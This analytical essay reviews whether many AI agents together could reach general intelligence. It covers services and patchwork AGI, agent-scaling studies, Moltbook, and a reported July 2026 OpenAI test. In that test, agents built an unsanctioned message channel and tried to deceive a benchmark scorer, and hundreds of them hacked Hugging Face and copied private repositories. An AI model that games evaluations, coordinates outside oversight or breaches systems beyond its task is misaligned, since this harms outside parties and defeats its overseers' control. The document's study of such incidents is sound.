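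Both search systems need an archive of earlier versions so they can return to an idea that looked poor at first, and a device network could easily store one. The network could also run the tests, since each test can run separately. An AlphaEvolve-like program connected to a million home computers could test many more programs at once.

In Bostrom's relation this might lower R, but a would still depend on the language model.

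## General ability from many specialised AI agents

The network hypothesis looks much stronger if the network already contains language models. Companies and individuals now run many kinds of AI agent, each with its own tools and strengths. Perhaps no single agent can do everything a person can, but a large enough group might, even if nobody planned the combination.

### Services instead of a single mind

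In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the usual picture of a superintelligence as one rational agent pursuing a goal. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, starts from how people produce AI and what they use it for. Research and development yields systems that each provide a service, such as translating a text or diagnosing a disease. The range of services could grow to cover every task that people do. In a passage that Pablo (2022) quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum, Drexler calls agents "a class of service-providing products" and denies that progress has to depend on them.

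Services could also take over the development of AI. One service might propose a design, another might train it and a third might test the result. Shah (2019) describes how this would lead to recursive improvement and superhuman abilities before anybody had built a single general agent. Such a collection could meet all four conditions for an intelligence explosion, provided that some of its services were good at AI research, though people would have to build those services first.

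Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Four years later, he thought his abstract model still fitted, although language models were nothing like the technology he had expected. But a company can now sell translation, programming and medical advice from one set of weights, so a wide range of services is no longer evidence of many narrow systems.

### Patchwork AGI

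In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind update the idea. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, may first appear as a patchwork of many agents that each fall short of AGI.

The argument starts from the premise that agents have complementary skills. Some have search tools and others can run code. Agents also differ in their scaffolding, the software around a model that guides how it works through a task. Scaffolding designed for law or finance tends to help in that field and can get in the way elsewhere, so agents specialise even when their underlying models are similar. Cost also encourages specialisation, because few businesses want to pay for the most capable model when a cheaper specialist is good enough.

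Agents can then delegate work to whichever agent does it best. In the example that Tomašev and colleagues give, a user wants a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures.
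5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the four agents has everything needed to write the report, so the ability belongs to the group. But each agent may lack little more than tools. If Agent A had a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code, it could probably write the report alone, because its model can already explain what revenue is and why a trend in it matters. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turns the specialists into a library of skills for one agent. The single agent performed nearly as well as the team, with far fewer tokens and less delay. The method failed when the library grew too large, mainly because the agent confused similar skills.

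For a patchwork of agents to cover nearly all human work, agents from unrelated developers would have to find and understand each other. Tomašev and colleagues therefore emphasise shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks. These standards lower transaction costs, meaning the expense and effort of connecting agents and fitting them into a business. The network will be sparse while those costs stay high, but if they fall close to zero, it could grow faster than anyone can make it safe.

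General ability might arrive gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody introduces an orchestrator that is much better at dividing up tasks and choosing agents. Such an orchestrator resembles Bostrom's missing ingredient, but this scenario requires less of a coincidence, because the agents can already reason and the orchestrator only has to organise them. Tomašev and colleagues think the agents might not even need a central orchestrator, because they could borrow or buy each other's skills.

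*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that better routing or clearer messages could tip a population of agents into coordinated work without changing the agents themselves, so tests of individual agents would miss the improvement. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking instead for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can, across a wide enough range of subjects.

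People might fill some of the gaps. If they also set the goals, the result would be much like the global brain, and its ability to do human work would be unsurprising. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a group as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents chose the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs.

Part of the argument is already dated. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues argued that single agents were still limited, noting that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of 16 hours or more, which is about as far as METR's tasks can reliably measure. Agents still have uneven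 skills, but a single agent can now finish many jobs that would once have justified a team.

Patchwork AGI would match human ability without greatly exceeding it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it plausible that many AGI agents could form collective structures, such as fully automated corporations, whose abilities far exceed the sum of their members' abilities. Each agent in that scenario has general human-level ability before it joins.

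### A plural intelligence explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next explosion to be plural and social, as they think earlier ones were. They reject the idea of one machine improving itself until it far surpasses everyone. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy allowed institutions to do what no individual member could. For example, a Sumerian scribe keeping grain accounts did not understand the economy that the accounts helped to run.

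On this view, billions of people will work with hundreds of billions of agents in shifting combinations. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each copy part of the problem, and merge the results. Evans and colleagues see an early sign of this in Moltbook, a social network for agents.

The history is a good reason to expect groups to matter, but every group in it consisted of people or other primates, who were already intelligent. Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Good did, to mean a growth in what societies can do, which need not involve machines designing better machines. They say this explosion is already here.

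Evans and colleagues also cite evidence from single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce what they call a "society of thought", in which different perspectives question and correct one another. This behaviour increased during training that rewarded only correct answers, and strengthening it improved accuracy. These findings support the idea that debate is useful, but they also weaken the case for a network, since one model can apparently conduct the debate by itself.

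### A mathematical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a theoretical argument that systems of agents learn far more efficiently than a single model. Suppose that D numbers describe every input, but each task really depends on only a few of them, at most d. There are K tasks, with one specialist for each, and N training examples altogether. Leaving out constants, the paper's formulas are:

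error of one model ≈ N^(−1/D)

error of K specialists ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

For example, if D = 20, d = 5 and K = 10, the formulas give an error of 0.50 for the single model and 0.63 for the specialists with a million examples. With ten billion, the errors are 0.32 and 0.10. The specialists' error is slightly higher at first because it is multiplied by K, but it falls much faster with more data. Liao and colleagues call the advantage exponential because the number of examples the single model needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with D.

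Most of the advantage comes from assuming that the single model has to learn the whole 20-dimensional space as though it had no structure, while each specialist receives only the part that matters. Real neural networks can learn some of that structure. An earlier formula in the same paper makes the error of a transformer, the usual design for language models, depend on the dimension of the task and not on the full dimension D. If the single model could exploit structure equally well, the difference in learning speed would disappear.

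The derivation also assumes a router that nearly always picks the right specialist, and tasks that have almost nothing in common. AI research doesn't fit the second assumption, because it draws on programming, mathematics and clear writing at once. Some large models already contain specialised sub-networks and a router, a design called mixture of experts. Liao and colleagues accept that this works on the same principle, but argue that agents can also take many steps, use tools and combine in more complicated ways. So the mathematics mainly supports specialisation, which doesn't require separate agents.

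Even on these assumptions, more agents can make the system worse. With a neural network as the router, the bound on its error rate grows with the square root of K, the number of specialists. Quadrupling the specialists therefore roughly doubles the bound, unless the router gets more training too. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is a best number of agents, but this holds only if each task becomes simpler as the work is split more finely. Otherwise both parts of their formula rise with K, and splitting never helps.

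### Would an archipelago of experts count?

A group of specialised agents might do everything a person can, and some people would still not consider it intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", as physicists do when they apply the inverse-square law to gravity, electricity and sound. By that definition, a huge collection of specialised calculators would not be intelligent, because it could do more only by adding more calculators.

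Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that most human expertise would fail this test. In one experiment, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who split up his army to attack a fortress along several roads, but only 3 of 15 found the solution when nobody hinted that the story was relevant. Experts also transfer their skills poorly. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and expert bridge players have more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary rule changes.

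Kilov concludes that if this counts as intelligence in people, an "archipelago of experts" should count as general intelligence. Such an archipelago could consist of millions of modules with no unifying principle, each excellent in its own small field.

This is a fair argument about the word, and it gives a network of simple parts its best chance, because the modules need not be general. But the evidence about people is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. In one version of the study, all the participants solved the tumour problem when they were told to use the military story. A bridge player can also learn accounting, whereas an archipelago without an accounting module can't do accounting until somebody builds one. An intelligence explosion depends on the ability to add new fields, and an archipelago would have that ability only if some of its modules could do AI research.

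### The agent-scaling experiment

How well do teams of agents actually work? Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
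- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the problem with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk among themselves.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model became unavailable before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. Every architecture had the same prompts, tools and total computation, so the agents in a team had to share the amount that a single agent could use alone. If total computation had not been matched, a team might have outperformed a single agent simply by using more of it.

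The changes in the table are relative. On the finance benchmark, for instance, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, an increase of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
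| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

The average effect across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, but it varied widely depending on whether the work could be divided among agents. In the finance tasks, one agent could follow the news while another read official filings and a third looked at the company's operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although this information was immediately available, and used up its budget on messages.

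Communication also gets more expensive as a team grows. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, a turn being one round of reasoning and response, and a centralised team needed 27.7. Kim and colleagues fitted this curve for n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The estimate for ten agents is about 157 turns. On a fixed computing budget, that leaves each agent very little for its own thinking, and the researchers found that this becomes a serious problem beyond three or four agents.

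The paper's most quoted figures concern errors. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams, whose orchestrator could catch mistakes, amplified them 4.4 times. These are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of the extra effort that coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Such teams failed on 63.0% of tasks overall, compared with 53.4% for single agents:

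63.0 ÷ 53.4 ≈ 1.18

They failed about 18% more often. Checking each other's work clearly helps, but the effect on final results is much smaller than the headline figure.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the term for it in their equation is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The related term that remains significant shows only that teams also do better on tasks where single agents succeed more often. Workbench is an exception, since a decentralised team improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The finding is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but 45% is a rough guide.

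The fitted equation as a whole has similar weaknesses. It has 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. A much simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. The full equation correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the combinations held back from the fitting. But when Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on the web benchmark, it wrongly predicted for each one that hybrid teams would do best.

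The best teams still outperformed single agents with those newer models. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 36% and 50%.

In a smaller test directly relevant to patchwork AGI, variety among models was not valuable in itself. Compared with using the stronger model throughout, mixing stronger and weaker models lowered success by 12.6 percentage points on average in centralised teams and raised it by 2 points in decentralised teams. These models differed mostly in general ability, and teams of true specialists might do better.

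### Newer models and larger teams

Later studies partly support these results. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) extends the comparison to agents that serve a user and concludes that anyone who proposes a team of agents should have to show that it helps.

*Agensh* (September 2026) reports results more favourable to large groups. GPT-5.6 Sol agents were tested on five demanding tasks, scored by the percentage of software tests passed after six hours. One agent averaged 19.3%, 8 agents 20.7%, 32 agents 26.5% and 128 agents 28.8%. On one task, the researchers tested up to 1,024 agents, which scored 55.1%, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 33.9% for one.

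These groups beat a single agent given the same time, which is a useful kind of collective intelligence. But *Agensh* held the time limit constant, whereas Kim and colleagues held the amount of computation constant. The two results are compatible because 128 agents can do far more computing in six hours than one agent can. A single strong agent may be better when computers are scarce, but a large group makes more sense when millions of machines are idle and the answer is urgent. Even then, the gain from adding agents can be small, since going from 128 to 1,024 added only about four points.

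Adding more agents may, by itself, achieve almost nothing. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) describes a simulation in which five times as many agents raised a measure of realism from 81.8% to 82.0%, while the agents' behaviour became more alike. A different design that preserved the differences between agents gained more. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found that as its organisations of agents grew, their code output grew more slowly than their size, while their public messages grew faster. It also points out that in one very large run at a frontier laboratory, people assigned the problems and passed insights between groups, and nobody tried a single agent for comparison.

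Only some AI research can be divided among agents. Agents can test many variations of a training method separately, but deciding what to try next depends on the results, and understanding an unexpected result may take a single line of reasoning.

### What this means for ordinary devices

If a thermostat, a security camera and an electronic price label replaced Agents B, C and D in the financial example, they could supply a temperature, a picture and a price. None could understand a request, read a company's accounts or notice another device's mistake, so Agent A would have to do all the reasoning.

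Devices could still serve a patchwork as tools, giving its agents sensors to read and switches and motors to operate.

The parts of Kilov's archipelago can be individually narrow, as can some of Drexler's services. But covering most human work would take a module for nearly every skill. A billion thermostats all have the same skill, and connecting devices doesn't create the missing modules. *Role differentiation* reaches a related conclusion from its theory of how agents divide up work. In that theory, crude agents "sustain a coder and a reviewer, not an organization", and more capable agents can sustain more distinct roles.

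Home hubs and personal computers that run small language models, by contrast, could be members of a patchwork and not just its tools. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker agents have more to gain from working together. But if a network of such machines achieved general ability, it would not show that simple parts are enough, because every member would already contain a general-purpose model.

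## Two populations of AI agents: Moltbook and the July 2026 OpenAI test

Two large populations of AI agents were studied closely in 2026. The agents in both ran capable language models, and nobody had assigned them to work together. On the social network Moltbook, the agents mostly ignored one another. In a test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and ran joint projects for days.

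### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site whose members are AI agents, opened in January 2026. It has the usual posts, comments, upvotes and topic forums. The agents run on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model a memory and runs it in a loop of browsing, posting and replying.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) put Moltbook's population at about 2.6 million agents. Far fewer were active at any one time. The site received tens of thousands of posts a day, so even if no agent posted twice, fewer than one in twenty posted on a given day.

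It is also unclear how much of the activity was the agents' own. Somebody has to set up each agent and write its first instructions, and that person can presumably tell it what to post, although Li, Li and Zhou treat Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop. They found that what an agent wrote about seemed to depend on its model or its initial prompt, and hardly at all on the agents it met. We would expect this if the owners' instructions mattered a great deal. A striking post on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone.

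### The Superminds Test

Does a population this large become collectively intelligent by itself? Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, tried to find out by experiment. They write the condition for collective intelligence as a formula:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > the largest of f₁, …, fₙ

Each f is the result one agent gets alone, I is how the agents interact, and g is the group's result. The group has to meet this condition without anyone imposing a hierarchy or rules for working together. Adding more agents changes nothing if they never read each other's posts.

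The researchers put "probing agents" on the site, which looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers. The probing agents did not steer the discussion that followed. There were three tiers of task, each requiring an ability that the tier above it also needs:

- **Joint reasoning.** A probing agent posted a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. A language model then judged whether any single comment had the right answer, and whether the thread as a whole arrived at it.
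- **Information synthesis.** A probing agent posted a school maths problem, and others posted the necessary facts as separate comments. One problem asked for a basketball player's total score over four years. The number of games per year was in one comment and the points per game in another.
- **Basic interaction.** A probing agent posted a number and a rule, such as counting up in twos, and the next agent only had to give the next number.

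| Tier | Tasks posted | Tasks that got a reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 35 (1.6%) | A comment had the right answer to 4 questions; the whole thread arrived at it for 3 |
| Information synthesis | 103 | 10 (9.7%) | 11 of 17 comments solved the problem |
| Basic interaction | 50 | 15 (30%) | 6 of 17 comments continued the count |

Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of the exam questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Li and colleagues chose these two because they were the most capable models that OpenClaw agents commonly used. Moltbook's agents answered 0.19% of the questions correctly when any correct comment counted, and 0.14% when the thread as a whole had to reach the correct answer.

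Nearly all of that gap comes from questions that drew no reply. On the 35 questions that drew any, Moltbook's commenters got 4 right, GPT-5.2 got 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 7. These counts are too small to show that agents reason worse on Moltbook than they do alone. There is also no sign that discussion helped, since the threads did no better than their best single comments. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. Agents praised a question or called it interesting, and very few tried to answer it.

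To test whether the discussions still contained useful hints, the researchers removed any comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models did better on the 35 questions with the comments, one did the same and five did worse. The improvements may be luck. GPT-5.2 got 3 questions right without the comments and 5 with them, but it had also got 5 right without them in the main comparison.

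The maths problems are more informative about ability. Of the 17 comments, 12 attempted a solution and 11 of those were correct. Agents could therefore combine facts from several sources when they tried, but they seldom did.

Li and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was sparse and shallow interaction, not the agents' individual intelligence. Threads on ordinary posts were also shallow, typically about one reply deep. The most popular posts attracted nearly ten different repliers on average, but their threads had a mean depth of only 1.5, so the repliers hardly conversed with one another.

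This explains why the group failed but not why the agents interacted so little. They had no evident reason to work on a stranger's exam question. People on a social network might also scroll past 2,158 exam questions, and the study has no human site for comparison. The study is still a fair test of the claim that a large number of agents is enough. Two million agents with good models and a place to talk did not form a problem-solving group on their own.

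### Contact without influence

Li, Li and Zhou asked instead whether agents on Moltbook change through contact with one another, as people in a community do. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the lists for each day. After the first burst of growth, the average hardly changed from one day to the next, but the agents did not become more alike. Their posts remained very different from each other, and new phrases kept replacing old ones.

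The agents showed what the researchers call inertia. They did not adjust their posts in response to votes or comments, or become more like the agents they interacted with. No agent or post stayed influential for long. The population had no shared memory of which members were influential, and agents relied on invented references to them.

The two studies, which share several authors, describe the site differently. *Superminds Test* blames a lack of interaction, while Li, Li and Zhou report dense and sustained interaction that had no effect. Both descriptions can be true, because the site has many comments in total but most threads stop after one round. But they suggest different remedies. Prompting agents to reply more could help if the problem is too few replies, but not if replies don't influence the agents that receive them.

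On this evidence, Moltbook is a poor example of the plural intelligence explosion that Evans and colleagues expect.

### The July 2026 test at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the company ran tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work independently.

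The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not give access to the data. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible left a request for help on a shared internal service that was not meant for messages. Other agents found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

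Most of the messages that METR could classify shared information or ideas. About half as many were questions or requests. The agents also exchanged thousands of files containing notes and programs, and when one agent made a discovery, others could be using it soon afterwards.

The agent that started the board had a limited computing budget. About ten hours later, a newcomer appeared with the same task and a much larger budget, and the founder gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer became the board's main organiser. It set other agents to work on several approaches to the same problem, and they often passed parts of the work on. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work directly or indirectly from this organiser.

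The result was less centralised than Axios's phrase "sprawling hierarchy" suggests. METR estimates that the organiser sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other coordinators took over for particular projects, and many agents joined whatever work was under way.

The agents also developed rules that let them claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. These rules often worked, but one agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Other agents overwrote each other's work.

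Some conventions spread by imitation. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but no others used it. A few hours later, a different agent had the same idea because the main board had become too crowded. This time other agents adopted it, and one that copied the design eventually collected 124 entries in its inbox. Moltbook's agents had shown almost no sign of this kind of influence.

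### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' shared aim was to get a passing score on tasks they could not complete honestly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours they had a way to produce the required answer for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent the next few days looking for a way to deceive that check.

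OpenAI had not included the check in its version of the test. METR says the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong page about the report, points out that ExploitGym's published software does penalise such answers, so the inference was reasonable. But it was wrong, and hundreds of agents built their work on it.

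The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this search. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that other people had exposed online, and the next morning it found a weakness in the company's systems. After a second agent confirmed the weakness and posted the result, hundreds more stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. In total, about 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained access to parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied four private code repositories.

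METR used AI to label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The AI labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as interested in helping other agents. OpenAI's report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions, whereas METR thinks understanding the scorer was the more important aim. Both motives were probably common, since the labels overlap so much, but METR did not have time to check the labels in detail.

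Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few refused to take part. One refused because it judged the activity malicious. Some agents even accepted experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. Organisers looked for agents that had little budget left or believed they were already disqualified, and pressed them to volunteer for the sake of the rest.

### Did the group beat its best member?

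METR believes that the agents reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest case is how they learned about the scoring. An agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so a lone agent could not use anything it learned afterwards. Some agents on the board submitted as an experiment and arranged for information about the scoring to reach those still running. One of them revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Learning this way takes at least two agents, so it is an ability of the group.

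It is much harder to say whether the group did better than its best member would have done alone. METR says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had found no general method they trusted. Nobody tested how far a single agent would get with the combined computing budget of all 1,200, the kind of comparison that made the agent-scaling experiment informative.

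The evidence also has unusual weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company decided which period and questions they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read most of this material. METR warns that the model's summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The message counts are more reliable because they come from the board itself.

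### Why the two populations behaved so differently

| | Moltbook | OpenAI test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Various, often GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly an unreleased, highly persistent model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Common task | None | Passing the same hacking test |
| Shared memory | A public archive that agents rarely built on | Notes, tools and conventions that agents reused |
| Feedback | Votes and comments, which agents mostly ignored | Attempts that visibly worked or failed, and that others could repeat |

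The models at OpenAI were newer and probably more capable. But greater ability can't be the whole explanation, because Moltbook's agents failed to continue a simple count even though they usually got the maths right when they attempted it. Persistence may matter more, since OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

There is better evidence for the importance of the task. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Allowing for the size of each group, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

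(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

In the OpenAI test, agents with impossible tasks had a reason to look for help, and because many had the same problem, a general solution would have been useful to all of them. On Moltbook, an agent gained nothing by solving a stranger's maths problem.

The two populations differed less in memory than the table may suggest. Moltbook also keeps old posts where any agent can read them. But the OpenAI agents had a use for what others had written, and could often check it quickly by trying it. An agent on Moltbook has no comparable way to test a post about the meaning of friendship.

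These explanations are plausible, but we can't separate them by comparing only two cases, since the model, task, memory and feedback all differed. Even within OpenAI's test, the effects of difficulty and longer reasoning may be partly the same, because an impossible task tends to keep an agent working longer.

Training is another possible cause. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It reports that when the tool was switched off during training, agents sometimes learned to use improvised channels, and that training then reinforced the habit. The July group's organisation was spontaneous in the sense that nobody designed it, but its members had already learned to cooperate. There is no sign that Moltbook's agents had comparable training for dealing with strangers on a social network.

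The two studies also selected agents differently. *Superminds Test* posted tasks for whichever agents happened to be browsing. METR studied agents that had already found the board. These were at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. A study of only the most talkative 6% of Moltbook's agents might have found more interaction than *Superminds Test* did.

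Separating the causes would require controlled experiments. Researchers could give the same model only solvable tasks, remove the message board, or offer Moltbook's agents a shared goal with a score. No one can repeat the July test exactly for now, because OpenAI has deactivated the main model and barred its own researchers from using it.

### Coordination, superintelligence and self-improvement

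The July agents were good at the work OpenAI was testing. Single agents made the most important discoveries in the attack, and the board spread them quickly. This combination is dangerous, and one of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". But a group can be dangerous while falling far short of superintelligence, and the incident tested only a small part of intellectual work. Even within its speciality, the group pursued a check that did not exist and repeatedly made confident but wrong forecasts of when its own machines would restart.

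The agents came closest to self-improvement by accumulating tools and conventions. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing important messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Later agents found the board and adopted the same practice, so knowledge outlasted the agents that had produced it. This could make later agents more effective, but it did not give them a better underlying model, and METR's account describes no attempt to train one.

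The weights had changed earlier, during OpenAI's own training. When agents used improvised channels and received a reward, training made this behaviour more likely in future versions. The model therefore learned from agents' experience of working together, although nobody had intended it to. This made the model more likely to cooperate, but there is no evidence that it made the model better at AI research.
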